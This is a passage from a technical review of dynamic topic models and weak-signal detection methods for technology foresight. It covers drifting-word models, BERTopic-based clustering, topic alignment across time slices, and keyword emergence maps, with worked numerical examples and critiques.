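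The forward estimates from a full fit still contain hindsight, because texts from all years influence the imaginary measurements and which words belong to which topic. The vocabulary also covers the whole period, and softmax never returns exactly zero, so a word coined in 2020 has some probability in 2014. Recovering what an analyst would have seen at the end of 2016 requires discarding everything later and fitting the model again.

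### The *Science* experiment

Blei and Lafferty tried their model on 30,000 articles from the journal *Science*, 250 from each of 120 years beginning in 1881. The scanned text ran to about 7.5 million words. They reduced words to their stems, then dropped function words and any term that occurred fewer than 25 times. Fitting 20 topics took about four hours on a laptop.

The topics were recognisable and changed plausibly. The top words in the physics topic were "force", "energy" and "motion" in 1881. By 2000 they were "state", "energy" and "electron", and "quantum" had entered the top ten. In a simpler test without topics, the Kalman filter smoothed out small fluctuations in individual words but kept large peaks, such as a spike for "Darwin" near 1910, perhaps because of the centenary of his birth. An alternative based on wavelets, which can represent abrupt changes better, separated two spikes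 for "Einstein" in the 1920s.

Blei and Lafferty also tested how well the dynamic model predicted new articles. At five-year intervals from 1900, they fitted three models with 20 topics each: the dynamic model, a static model of all the years so far, and a static model of the latest year alone. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to the next year's articles, and the dynamic model scored highest every time. All three predicted less well in later decades, which Blei and Lafferty tentatively attributed to growing specialisation in scientific language.

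This test was fair because the models used only earlier articles. It supports the idea that vocabulary drifts, since old articles improved predictions only when the model could discount outdated wording. But the test measures how well a model predicts the words of next year's articles overall, so a model could do well by getting the common words right and still miss every new technology. One year is also a short horizon for foresight.

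### A fixed number of topics

The model has the same topics in every time slice, so a model with 20 topics in 1881 has the same 20, much altered, in 1999. A topic's share can shrink to almost nothing, but no topic can begin, end, split or merge.

Like a static model, a dynamic model has to assign the words of a new subject to existing topics. But because the word lists can drift, texts about remote operators might gradually take over a topic that used to be about mobile networks. The chart would then show one topic with a long history and a changing vocabulary, when one subject had faded and an unrelated one had arrived. Choosing a larger number of topics leaves more room for new subjects, but the model will also divide the early texts into that many topics, whether or not the divisions make sense.

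Blei and Lafferty thought that modelling how topics appear and disappear was perhaps the most promising extension of their work. They hoped it might identify the documents that started a new theme, which would be very useful for foresight. Models with topic births and deaths do exist, including Timeline, which *BERTilda* (2026) mentions. But *BERTilda* also notes that dynamic models often leave splits and merges implicit, so people have to infer them from the results. Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coherence*, criticise rigid one-to-one chains for the same reason. Their method matches the whole set of topics in one slice to the whole set in the next, so one topic can have several successors. Methods that cluster each slice's documents separately avoid a fixed number of topics, but then need a way to match clusters across slices.

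### Continuous time

The original model treats all gaps between neighbouring slices as equal. Wang, Blei and Heckerman (2012), in *Continuous Time Dynamic Topic Models*, replace the fixed step with Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. The variance of a step is proportional to the time elapsed, so a two-year gap allows twice the variance of a one-year gap. The continuous-time model suits corpora with irregular dates, including those where the analyst has merged sparse early years.

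Very fine slices would normally take too much memory, because the model stores a number for every word in every topic at every date. Most words are absent on most dates, and Wang and colleagues use this to save memory. When a word doesn't occur, its estimate stays the same and its variance grows, so the next measurement gets more weight. With the figures used above, that weight is 30% after a one-year gap and 42% after a three-year gap. On 6,243 issues of *Science*, with 10 topics and a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the method reduced memory use from 2.3 to 0.8 gigabytes.

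Finer dates didn't always help when Wang and colleagues tested how well the model could date news stories about American presidential elections from their words. The version with the finest dates did worse on both collections, which had only 1,342 and 1,040 documents. A continuous model avoids the extra computation that narrow time slices require, but it can't make up for having too few documents.

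### Topics as moving points

In the 2006 model, each word drifts independently, so the model can't use a rise in "camera" to predict a rise in "lens". *The Dynamic Embedded Topic Model* (Dieng, Ruiz and Blei, 2019) gives each word an embedding and places the topics in the same space. A word's probability in a topic is proportional to *e* raised to the inner product of the word's embedding and the topic's (the sum of the products of their matching numbers). The word embeddings are fixed, while the topic embeddings change by Gaussian steps from one time slice to the next.

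Suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional, with "lidar" at (2, 0), "camera" at (0, 2) and the much rarer "dashcam" at (0, 1.8), and the sensing topic moves from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.5). The topic's inner product with "lidar" falls from 3 to 1, while its inner product with "camera" rises from 1 to 3 and with "dashcam" from 0.9 to 2.7. The same movement raises both camera words, even if "dashcam" occurs only twice. The model can even assign a probability to a word that is missing from the corpus, if an embedding for it is available.

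This helps with rare words, which the older model handles badly, but it carries a risk for weak signals. The curve for "dashcam" now depends mostly on words with similar embeddings, so it can rise even when nobody is writing more about dashcams. An analyst should check the raw counts before reporting such a rise. Each word also has the same embedding in every time slice, so the model can't represent a change in what the word means.

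Dieng and colleagues used neural networks to speed up the fitting. One network estimates a document's mixture from its word counts, and another tracks the typical mixture over time from the average word counts of successive slices. They compared their model with the 2006 model on United Nations debates, computational linguistics abstracts and articles from *Science*. Theirs was generally better at predicting the missing part of a document and took much less time to fit. Fitting the 2006 model with the newer technique made it faster but less accurate, so the improvement in prediction came from the embeddings. In the debates, a climate topic moved from the ozone layer in the 1990s to global warming and emissions by 2015.

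A topic that follows a random walk can drift arbitrarily far from where it started. *Dynamic Topic Modeling with a Higher-Order Hypergraphical Representation* (2026) instead assumes that each topic's words fluctuate moderately around their average over time, while topic shares can change freely. This probably suits settled subjects better than a technology whose vocabulary is changing permanently. The model also separates whether a word occurs in a document from how often it is repeated there, so one article that uses "robotaxi" forty times need not be treated like forty articles that mention it.

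### Repetitive topics and the chain-free model

Wu and colleagues also found that in chained models, topics within a slice tended to become copies of one another. In the *New York Times* output for 2015, three of the topics were about Donald Trump, the presidency and Washington politics, and they shared many of their top words. When the number of topics is fixed, such copies leave less room for other subjects.

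Their chain-free model replaces the random walk with three forces on the topic embeddings. The first pulls each topic towards its own position in the previous slice, the second pushes it away from the other topics in its slice, and the third pushes it away from any top word that doesn't occur in that slice's documents. When Wu and colleagues removed the first two forces together in a test on papers from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, diversity (a score for how little the topics' top words overlap) fell from 0.85 to 0.47. Removing the third lowered coherence, which measures how well a topic's top words belong together, from 0.58 to 0.48.

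The third force would keep "covid" out of 2017, but it acts only on words that never appear in a slice. "Coronavirus" is an older word, and a single article in the slice about another coronavirus would stop the force from acting on it. The model also fits all the slices together, so later texts still influence earlier topics. The number of topics is still fixed.

### Learning one slice at a time

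The *Continual Neural Topic Model* of James, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) processes the slices in order without revisiting earlier ones. It keeps a set of global topics as a long-term memory. For each new slice, it learns the adjustments to these topics that best fit the new documents, then moves the global topics part of the way towards the adjusted ones. With the paper's settings, the global topics move 19% of the way at the tenth slice and 12% at the twentieth.

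Because later documents never alter earlier slices, the curves come closer to what an analyst would have seen at the time. This helps with foresight, provided that the analyst also builds the vocabulary without using later documents. But a poor fit to the early slices is never corrected. James and colleagues blame sparse early slices for the model's middling results on one corpus of conference papers. They also say that the model needs a lot of data, may miss rapid shifts, and doesn't allow topics to appear or disappear.

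James and colleagues compared six models on six corpora, using a score that combines coherence and diversity. Their own model had the best average rank, 1.6, and the 2006 model came second with 2.1. The chain-free model averaged 3.8 and the dynamic embedded topic model 4.3. In tests by Wu and colleagues, however, the chain-free model beat both the 2006 model and the dynamic embedded topic model on every corpus. The two teams used different corpora and coherence scores, and each found its own model best. There is little reason to assume that a newer model will be better on a particular corpus, and the 2006 model is still a respectable choice.

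The models also differ in how much change they show. In a preprint of the same study, James, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) scored how gradually each topic's top words changed, with higher scores for more gradual change. The dynamic embedded topic model scored between 0.65 and 0.87 on the six corpora, and the continual model between 0.19 and 0.60. Two analysts using different models on the same texts could therefore reach different conclusions about how fast a field is moving.

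### Keeping topics comparable across corpora

A foresight study may need to compare papers with patents, or either with news. If the analyst fits a separate model to each corpus, the topic numbers are arbitrary, and topic 7 in the patents may have no counterpart in the news. The analyst can try to match the topics afterwards, but this is unreliable.

In *Dynamic Topic Modeling for Cross-Corpus Temporal Analysis*, Li and Kogut (2026) design the model so that topics match across corpora. They first fit one dynamic embedded topic model to all the corpora together, weighting them equally. They then freeze it and fit offsets from the shared topics for each corpus, penalizing offsets that are large or change abruptly. Topic 7 is therefore the same topic in every corpus, but its vocabulary can differ between them.

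They tested the method on American magazines and newspapers, the *Harvard Business Review*, and the *International Labour Review*, from 1922 to 2019. For each topic in one corpus, they found the topic with the most similar history in another and checked whether the two had the same topic number. The numbers matched in 97.5% of cases, compared with 17.9% when each corpus could freely retrain the same shared starting model. Without the penalties, the match rate fell to 34%, so the penalties produce much of the agreement. A high rate therefore means that the topics have stayed comparable, but it isn't independent evidence that the corpora discuss the same subjects.

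The constraint also made the model fit the magazines and newspapers worse than a separate model did, although it fitted the two journals better. Li and Kogut chose only 20 topics and five-year slices, because more topics produced repetition and shorter slices made the histories less stable. They dropped every word that appeared in fewer than 100 of their 500-word chunks. Those choices are reasonable for a century of economic history, but they would remove most weak signals.

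### Dates as covariates

Structural topic models treat a document's date as a covariate, a known fact that may help explain its mixture of topics. In the simplest version, each topic has one fixed word list, and only the topic's share depends on the date. This version cannot capture drifting vocabulary, but it makes it easier to relate shares to other facts, such as which newspaper published the article.

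In *Bridging robotics/AI and real-world labs*, Loewe and Ott (2025) fitted such a model to 3,801 German newspaper articles from January 2016 to June 2023. The articles came from two searches, one for articles about robots and artificial intelligence and one for articles about "real-world labs", where researchers and officials try out technologies and rules in everyday settings. The model had 32 topics and two covariates, the publication date and the search that had found the article. The second covariate showed which topics belonged mainly to one debate and which bridged the two. An analyst could use a similar covariate to compare patents with news.

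The topic "Autonomous Cars" made up 3.75% of the corpus. Its vocabulary was among the least pleasant of all the topics, according to a dictionary that rates German words. Loewe and Ott explain that articles on self-driving cars tend to focus on accidents.

To date the topics, Loewe and Ott fitted each topic's share with a polynomial of degree ten, a smooth curve that can turn at most nine times. The curves show machine learning leading the coverage until 2019, and real-world labs for the energy transition among the top two topics from 2020. The topic "Chatbots and ChatGPT" became the largest in October 2022. They attribute its rise to the release of ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November.

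The likely explanation is again hindsight. A smooth curve can't jump, so to reach the high values of early 2023 it has to start climbing before the release that caused them. Some of the earlier articles were presumably about older chatbots, and interest in those may really have been growing. Refitting the model to articles published before the release, or counting the chatbot articles week by week, would show whether it was.

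## Clustering documents and linking the clusters over time

Most of the models described so far have a fixed number of topics, which is awkward for an analyst looking for new ones. Embedding-based topic models avoid this by clustering documents with similar meanings. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, introduced the best-known one, which works in four steps:

1. A pretrained language model turns each document into an embedding, often of 384 or 768 numbers.
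2. An algorithm called UMAP reduces each embedding to a few numbers, usually five, while trying to keep each document near its closest neighbours.
3. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for places where documents crowd together. Each crowd becomes a topic, and documents in the sparse areas between them become outliers.
4. A formula picks out the typical words of each cluster.

The second step is included because distances become uninformative in hundreds of dimensions. A document's nearest neighbour is then almost as far away as its most distant one, so dense groups of documents are hard to find.

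The analyst chooses the minimum size of a cluster, not the number of clusters. If the minimum is 15 documents, the 12 documents on a new subject will end up as outliers or inside a neighbouring cluster. Automatic tuning can make this worse. In *Automating Historical Insight Extraction from Large-Scale Newspaper Archives via Neural Topic Modeling* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2025), a search for better settings took more than 24 hours of computing time. It raised the minimum from 15 to 31 and left the quality of the topics largely unchanged.

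### Outliers and mixed documents

The outliers can be a large part of the corpus. Egger (2026), in *TriTopic*, ran BERTopic on four standard collections of news, newsgroup posts and paper abstracts. BERTopic left 18.8% of documents as outliers on average, and 27.8% in one of the news collections. Egger was presenting a rival tool that leaves none, and each collection had at most 2,000 documents. In the same tests, BERTopic's clusters still matched the known categories better on average than LDA's topics did.

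An analyst can force every outlier into the nearest cluster, but this may hide a new subject inside an old one. Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, drew on 1,140 runs of BERTopic and concluded that reducing the outliers mainly enlarges the largest topics. The evidence is mixed, since more outliers went with a higher imbalance score in one corpus and a lower score in the other. For foresight, it seems better to leave outliers unassigned and read the latest ones. The first texts on a new subject are likely to be among the outliers because they have few neighbours, and some researchers try to predict new topics from outliers.

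BERTopic also gives each document only one topic, so unlike LDA it can't divide Text E in the toy corpus between sensing and liability. Splitting long documents into paragraphs helps, though Grootendorst admits it isn't ideal.

An embedding can also blur distinctions that matter. Egger gives the example of two hotel reviews, one praising breakfast and the other dinner, that end up in the same "food" cluster. Articles about Level 2 and Level 4 cars might also be grouped together.

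### Finding the words that describe a cluster

The most frequent words describe a cluster badly, because "car" is frequent in every cluster of a corpus about cars. BERTopic instead uses class-based TF-IDF, which favours words that are common in one cluster and rare elsewhere. It joins all the documents in a cluster into one long text and gives word *x* in cluster *c* the score

*W*(*x*, *c*) = *tf*(*x*, *c*) × ln(1 + *A* / *f*(*x*))

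where *tf*(*x*, *c*) is the word's share of all the words in the cluster, *f*(*x*) is its count across all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. This version follows the software's documentation, BERTopic's *c-TF-IDF*. The original paper uses the raw count for *tf*, which gives higher scores to words in large clusters.

Suppose that there are two clusters of 100 words each, so that *A* is 100.

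| Word | Count in "sensing" | Count in "liability" | Score in "sensing" | Score in "liability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| lidar | 15 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| crash | 5 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| teleoperation | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

The score of "lidar" in the sensing cluster is 0.15 × ln(1 + 100/15), or 0.31. "Car" is the most frequent word in both clusters but doesn't have the highest score in either. In the sensing cluster, "teleoperation" occurs less than half as often as "crash" but scores almost as high because it appears in no other cluster. In a real cluster it would probably still miss the top ten, so an analyst looking for weak signals should print a longer list.

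### One clustering for the whole period

Analysts use the word "dynamic" for two different procedures built on these steps. The first, BERTopic's own, clusters the whole corpus once, ignoring the dates, and then recomputes each topic's words for each time slice. Only *tf* changes from slice to slice, while *A* and *f* keep their values for the whole corpus. In Grootendorst's example, a single topic covers car-related documents from 1990 and 2020, but "Tesla" and "self-driving" describe only the later ones.

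Clustering the documents from all years together, then dividing each cluster by time slice, gives the analyst a topic's share and vocabulary in every slice with little extra work. It also helps to find small topics. A topic with six documents a year has 60 after ten years, which is enough to form a cluster, while the six from a single year are not.

The drawback of clustering all years together is that later documents shape the earlier topics. If two texts mention remote operators in 2015 and 200 do so in 2024, the clustering will probably put them all in one topic with a curve that begins in 2015, even though an analyst in 2015 would have had only two stray documents. A single clustering also cannot show a topic splitting. If writing about insurance divides into premiums and criminal trials, the output will contain either one topic or two for the whole period.

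BERTopic's default settings add more hindsight. According to its guide, *Dynamic Topic Modeling*, the software averages each slice's word scores with the topic's scores for the whole period and with those of the previous slice. A word that scores 0.20 overall but was never used in 2014 will get 0.10 for that year from the first kind of averaging alone. The analyst can switch both off. In Grootendorst's tests on Donald Trump's tweets and United Nations speeches, averaging with the previous slice made almost no difference to topic coherence or diversity. BERTopic's topics were more coherent than the 2006 model's on both collections. They were more diverse on the tweets but less diverse on the speeches.

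Murugaraj and colleagues used this procedure on more than 148,000 newspaper articles and advertisements about nuclear power and nuclear safety from 1955 to 2018. The curves rose sharply after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Another peak, in 1995, coincided with the fiftieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. These matches suggest that the curves follow the coverage, although the dates of the events were already well known. Murugaraj and colleagues also warn that BERTopic can split a subject into several near-identical topics, which distorts the trend curves. An analyst should find and merge such duplicates before concluding that a subject is small or shrinking.

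### A separate clustering for each slice

The second procedure clusters each slice separately. If a new topic appears in 2017, it comes from a cluster in that year's texts, and later texts have no influence on it. But each slice needs enough documents to form clusters, and the analyst has to align the topics across slices afterwards. Tools such as BERTrend, which sorts topics into noise, weak signals and strong signals, depend on this alignment.

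Analysts usually align topics by comparing their centroids, where a topic's centroid is the average of its documents' embeddings. They link two topics if the cosine similarity between their centroids exceeds a threshold. The comparison is meaningful only if the same language model produces all the embeddings.

The choice of threshold can affect what seems to have happened. Suppose the 2016 insurance topic has its centroid at (4, 3), and the 2017 topics include one about premiums at (1, 0) and one about criminal trials at (0, 1). The insurance topic's similarity is 0.8 to premiums and 0.6 to trials.

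| Threshold | Links | Apparent history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Premiums and trials | Insurance split in two |
| 0.7 | Premiums only | Insurance continued, and trials are new |
| 0.9 | None | Insurance ended, and two new topics appeared |

The documents and clusters are the same in every row. Anyone who reports a new topic should therefore give the threshold and state whether the topic still counts as new at slightly lower values.

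Rahimi, Constantin and colleagues (2023) built an early model of this kind in *ANTM*. They divided scientific papers into three-year windows that overlapped by one year. A variant of UMAP kept the reduced embeddings of all the windows in the same space, and HDBSCAN clustered the papers within each window. They then ran HDBSCAN again on the cluster centroids to group similar clusters from different windows into evolving topics.

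ANTM produced 100 evolving topics from 168,000 computer science papers, while BERTopic produced 500 topics for the whole period. ANTM's topics were more coherent than BERTopic's and the 2006 model's, but slightly less diverse than BERTopic's. These scores measure only the quality of the word lists, not whether the links between clusters were right. Rahimi and colleagues left a measure of alignment quality to future work.

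One of their examples shows why such a measure matters. In *New York Times* articles, an evolving topic on foreign terrorism moves from Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2015 to ISIS in Iraq in 2016, and then to the Taliban in Afghanistan from 2017. A reader could reasonably call this one topic or three. The number of topics also depended heavily on the minimum cluster size. In a sample of the computer science papers, raising the minimum from 10 to 20 documents cut the number of clusters in the first slice from 266 to 131.

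### Movement that means something

Even a topic that hasn't changed will have a slightly different centroid in each slice, because each slice contains different documents. Morse, Runfola and Ford (2026), in *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus*, tested for this using 12.7 billion comments posted between 2006 and 2022. They divided each month's comments into 50 clusters and grouped similar centroids across the 204 months into 1,005 topic groups. For each group, they compared the centroid's path with a random walk that has no preferred direction.

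A group about religion moved in a consistent direction, and the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was about 0.001. For a group about laughing the probability was 0.15, so its movement could easily have been noise. The groups about government and science also drifted, while those about music and sports were fairly stable. Some groups moved a long way without any consistent direction, so distance alone is poor evidence that a subject is changing.

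Morse and colleagues clustered the full embeddings with k-means, a simpler algorithm that puts every document in a cluster, because running UMAP on every comment was impractical. Their method is too coarse to detect weak signals. The last five years contain more than nine billion comments, so an average cluster has about three million comments a month, and a small new subject is unlikely to form its own cluster.

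### Following the documents as well as the centroids

Similarity alone is a weak basis for linking topics over time when the whole corpus is about one technology. Most topics about self-driving cars, for example, resemble one another, so a topic may have several plausible successors. In *BERTilda*, Oliveira and Figueira add a second test, which estimates where a topic's documents would fall among the next time slice's topics and where that slice's documents would fall among the earlier topics.

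The software first runs BERTopic on each time slice. To measure outflow, it compares each document in an old topic with the topic centroids of the next slice and assigns the document to the most similar one if the similarity is at least 0.40. Outflow coverage is the fraction of the old topic's documents assigned to a given successor. Inflow coverage is the fraction of the successor's documents whose closest match in the earlier slice is the old topic.

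Suppose the insurance topic has 200 documents in 2016 and 60 of them flow to the trials topic of 2017. The outflow is 60/200, or 0.30. The trials topic has 80 documents, of which 56 trace back to insurance, so the inflow is 56/80, or 0.70. The numbers differ because 60 is a count of 2016 documents and 56 is a count of 2017 documents. The fractions suggest that the trials topic came mostly from the insurance topic, but that most of the insurance documents went elsewhere.

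The software keeps a link if the centroids have a similarity of at least 0.70 and both coverages are at least 0.30. It then labels the topics according to these rules:

| Label | Links required | Outflow | Inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | One successor, with similarity of at least 0.90 | At least 0.50 | At least 0.50 |
| Split | Two or more successors | At least 0.70 in total | At least 0.50 for each successor |
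| Merge | Two or more predecessors | At least 0.50 from each predecessor | At least 0.70 in total |
| Disappearance | No successor, or too little flow to the successors | Below 0.40 in total, or | below 0.40 in total |

Anything else gets the label "unclear".

If the similarity between insurance and trials is 0.80, the link just qualifies. If it is the only link, the total outflow of 0.30 is below 0.40, so insurance counts as having disappeared even though it has a recognised successor. If another 90 insurance documents flow to a topic about premiums, and this link also qualifies, with an inflow of 0.60, the total outflow is 0.75 and the label is "split". If one document fewer had gone to trials, that link would have failed. Premiums would then be the only successor, and the label would be "unclear" because an outflow of 0.45 is too low for a continuation and too high for a disappearance.

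The minimum outflow is a particular problem for weak signals. For example, a topic of 1,000 documents might send 50 to a new topic of 60 documents, 54 of which trace back to the older topic. The inflow of 0.90 is strong evidence of an offshoot, but the outflow is only 0.05, so the software drops the link and the new topic appears to have no predecessor. An analyst interested in small offshoots could lower the outflow threshold and keep the inflow threshold strict.

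The rules also have no label for the birth of a topic, though the analyst can look for topics without predecessors. Because the links join only neighbouring slices, a topic that vanishes for one slice and then returns will count as a disappearance followed by an unrelated new topic. *TopicTracker* (Kang and Sellis, 2021) allows links across longer gaps, and its labels include "born", "split", "fused", "dead" and "reborn".

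### How often people agreed with the labels

Oliveira and Figueira tested the labels on 357,896 tweets from the official accounts of US Congress members. They drew 30 events of each type at random from BERTilda's output, 120 in all. For each topic, three annotators saw its keywords and typical tweets alongside the three most similar candidates from the neighbouring time slice, and marked which candidates were related to it.

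| Event | Confirmed by at least two annotators | Confirmed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 87% | 53% |
| Disappearance | 80% | 57% |
| Split | 77% | 37% |
| Merge | 67% | 40% |

The low figures in the last column suggest that people often disagree about what counts as a split or a merge, so no set of rules could match everyone's judgement.

Oliveira and Figueira also tested simpler versions of their method on the same events. The annotators confirmed only 42% of the disappearances found using similarity alone. With only the forward assignment, they confirmed 56% of disappearances, but the rates for splits (83%) and merges (71%) were slightly higher than with the full method. There were so few events that the differences for splits and merges could easily be chance, so the results clearly support the backward assignment only for disappearances.

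The test used events taken from BERTilda's own output, so it measures how often the labels were right but not how many events BERTilda missed. A method that correctly identified one split and missed fifty others would get a perfect score. For foresight, missed events matter at least as much as false alarms. The test also did not cover births.

The overlap between slices also made continuity easier to find. Each slice covered seven days and began three days after the one before, so neighbouring slices shared four days. If people tweet at a steady rate, 57% of a slice's tweets are also in the next one, and these alone could give a topic enough outflow to count as a continuation. *BERTilda* acknowledges that overlap may inflate continuity. Yearly slices without overlap would be a harder test, and an analyst who uses them should check the thresholds against a hand-labelled sample.

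### Running the model again

UMAP uses random numbers, so two runs on the same corpus can produce different clusters. The analyst can make the runs identical by fixing the random seed, the number from which the computer generates the others. But this doesn't show that another seed would have given similar clusters. UMAP's documentation quotes a user's remark that "setting a random seed is like signing a waiver" stating that one has done enough tests.

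How much the results vary is disputed. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of QAnon radicalisation, compared three runs of each method on 12,747 posts with 50 topics. It used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two runs group the documents identically and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. BERTopic scored 0.87, a method using a large language model 0.53, and LDA 0.14. Egger found BERTopic slightly less stable than LDA, but measured how much each method's match with known categories varied between seeds. That match can be equally close in every run even if the documents are grouped differently each time.

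Agreement between runs doesn't mean the topics are right. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) generated 50 artificial corpora from ten known topics and fitted LDA to each one 50 times. The fits generally agreed with one another more than with the true topics.

Randomness matters more when the analyst clusters each slice separately, because a small change in one slice's clusters can turn a continuation into a split. Analysts can guard against this by repeating the whole procedure, including the alignment, with perhaps ten random seeds and counting how often each new topic or split appears. Those that appear in most runs deserve more attention.

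### Choosing between the models

When each time slice contains thousands of short texts, clustering each slice separately is probably the best way to look for new subjects. With only a few hundred documents a year, a single clustering of all the years, or a model that lets each topic's words drift, such as the 2006 one, will usually give steadier topics because both combine evidence from several years. Analysts can also combine methods, for example by finding new topics slice by slice and then using a single clustering to trace their earliest documents.

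| | Drifting-word model | One clustering for the whole period | Separate clustering of each slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus size | Copes with small slices; slow with very large corpora and vocabularies | Suits large corpora; combines years, which helps small topics | Suits very large corpora; every slice needs enough documents to form clusters |
| Text length | Suits long texts that mix several subjects | Suits short texts on one subject; long ones may need splitting | Same as for a single clustering |
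| Births and splits | Usually none, because the number of topics is fixed | A topic's share can rise from zero, but topics can't split or merge | Can show both, but the results depend on the thresholds |
| Repeatability | Can vary with the random starting values, so compare several runs | Varies with the seed, so compare several runs | Varies in every slice, and the links vary too |

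## Detecting weak signals

A fitted model can return hundreds of small topics, most of which will never become important. A weak-signal detector is a rule for choosing which ones an analyst should read about first. Most detectors look for something rare that is growing, but they differ in what they count and where they set the threshold between rare and common.

### Keyword maps

The first widely copied rule counts single words. Janghyeok Yoon proposed it in 2012 to put numbers on Hiltunen's distinction between a signal and an issue. The version below comes from Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2022), in *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning*. A word's degree of visibility stands for the signal:

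DoV(*i*, *j*) = (TF(*i*, *j*) / *N*(*j*)) × (1 − *w* × (*n* − *j*))

Here TF(*i*, *j*) is the number of times word *i* occurs in slice *j*, *N*(*j*) is the number of documents in that slice, and *n* is the number of slices. The time weight *w*, usually 0.05, makes older slices count for less. The degree of diffusion stands for the issue. It replaces occurrences with DF(*i*, *j*), the number of documents that contain the word:

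DoD(*i*, *j*) = (DF(*i*, *j*) / *N*(*j*)) × (1 − *w* × (*n* − *j*))

The second measure is a poor stand-in for the issue, since documents are only traces of it, however many there are.

The analyst then draws a keyword emergence map, with each word's average frequency on the horizontal axis and the growth in its visibility on the vertical axis. Lines at the two medians divide the map into quadrants. The example below uses invented figures for three time slices of 100 texts each, so the time weights are 0.90, 0.95 and 1.

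| Word | Uses in 2014, 2016, 2018 | Average uses | Visibility, 2014 | Visibility, 2018 | Growth per slice | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| camera | 40, 60, 90 | 63 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 58% | Strong signal |
| lidar | 60, 66, 72 | 66 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 15% | Well known but not strong |
| teleoperation | 2, 4, 8 | 4.7 | 0.018 | 0.080 | 111% | Weak signal |
| odometer | 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 0.054 | 0.040 | −14% | Latent signal |

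The visibility of "teleoperation" rises 4.4-fold in two steps, or about 110% per step. This is well above the median growth of 37%, while its average of 4.7 uses is far below the median of 34. The term is therefore in the weak-signal quadrant.

A second map, the keyword issue map, is built the same way but uses document counts. A word qualifies as a weak signal only if it falls in the weak quadrant of both maps. If all the uses of "teleoperation" in each slice had come from a single article, its document count would have stayed at one and the word would probably have fallen outside the weak quadrant of the second map.

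If the analyst measures every word over the same slices, the time weight multiplies all their growth factors by the same amount and so moves no word across the median. Its value still needs checking. *Exploring Future Signals of COVID-19 and Response to Information Diffusion* uses 0.05, but *Application of Social Big Data to Identify Trends of School Bullying Forms* gives the usual value as 0.5, which is probably a mistake. At 0.5, the slice two before the latest would have zero visibility and older ones would have negative visibility.

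Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier applied the maps to 21,590 papers on hypersonics, the study of flight at more than about five times the speed of sound. They divided 1985 to 2020 into three 12-year periods and found 112, 153 and 131 weak signals. Some, such as "aeroshell" (a rigid shell that protects a spacecraft from heat), later became strong. But nine words, including "mixer" and "acetylene", were weak signals in all three periods, so they were of little use as early warnings. The output also included uninformative words such as "hazard" and "kw".

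The method detected "glider" only in the last period, when it was already a strong signal, although missiles that glide to their targets had been in development since the early 2000s. This is possibly because the subject's vocabulary was spread over several words, such as "boost" and "glide". Single words also lack context. A rise in "teleoperation" could mean that robotaxi firms are hiring remote operators, that regulators are requiring them, or that the corpus now includes papers on remote surgery.

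### How BERTrend labels topics

Tracking topics instead of words restores some of that context. Boutaleb, Picault and Grosjean (2024), in *BERTrend*, do this for a stream of documents that arrives slice by slice. All three have an affiliation with RTE, which runs France's electricity transmission grid. For each new slice, the software goes through these steps:

1. It clusters the slice's documents with BERTopic, accepting clusters of only two documents.
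2. It compares each new topic with all the topics found so far. If the highest cosine similarity is at least 0.7, it merges the new topic into the most similar old one. Otherwise it starts a new topic.
3. It adds the number of new documents to the popularity of each topic that received any.
4. It reduces the popularity of each silent topic by multiplying it by exp(−λ × *d*²), where *d* is the number of days since the topic last received a document and λ is a constant such as 0.01.
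5. It pools the popularity values of all topics over a recent window, finds their 10th and 50th percentiles, and labels each topic.

| Popularity | Slope over the window | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 10th percentile | Any | Noise |
| Between the 10th and 50th percentiles | Rising | Weak signal |
| Between the 10th and 50th percentiles | Falling | Noise |
| Above the 50th percentile | Any | Strong signal |

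The label "noise" therefore covers both very small topics and mid-sized ones that have become less active. Each topic keeps its original embedding, which prevents a series of small changes from shifting it to a different subject.

Suppose a topic with a popularity of 10 receives no new documents for 14 days. With λ = 0.01, its popularity falls to 10 × exp(−0.01 × 196), or about 1.4. Because the number of days is squared, popularity falls only slightly over a short gap but almost to zero over a long one. It would be 9.1 after three days and 0.1 after 21.

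This calculation applies the formula once, to the topic's last active value. The published algorithm, read literally, applies it again in every inactive slice to the already decayed popularity. With two-day slices, the topic's popularity after 14 inactive days would then be about 0.04 instead of 1.4. Anyone reusing the method should check which version the code follows.

The decay also needs adjusting for slower sources. In a patent study with quarterly slices, a single quarter without a topic would multiply its popularity by about exp(−81), which is effectively zero. A weak signal may well be absent for a quarter, so the analyst would have to choose a far smaller λ or measure gaps in slices instead of days.

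### What the labels reward

Popularity accumulates, so any new document raises it, even when attention is fading. The two invented topics below have opposite histories.

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New documents on remote operators | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Popularity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| New documents on a court case | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Popularity | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

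Both topics end with a popularity of 12 and a rising slope, so they get the same label. If 12 lies between the two percentiles, BERTrend will classify the court case as a weak signal even though interest in it is fading. In effect, the slope test checks whether a topic has avoided long gaps without new documents, and reveals little about whether interest is growing. Charting the number of new documents in each slice beside the popularity curve would show the difference between the two topics.

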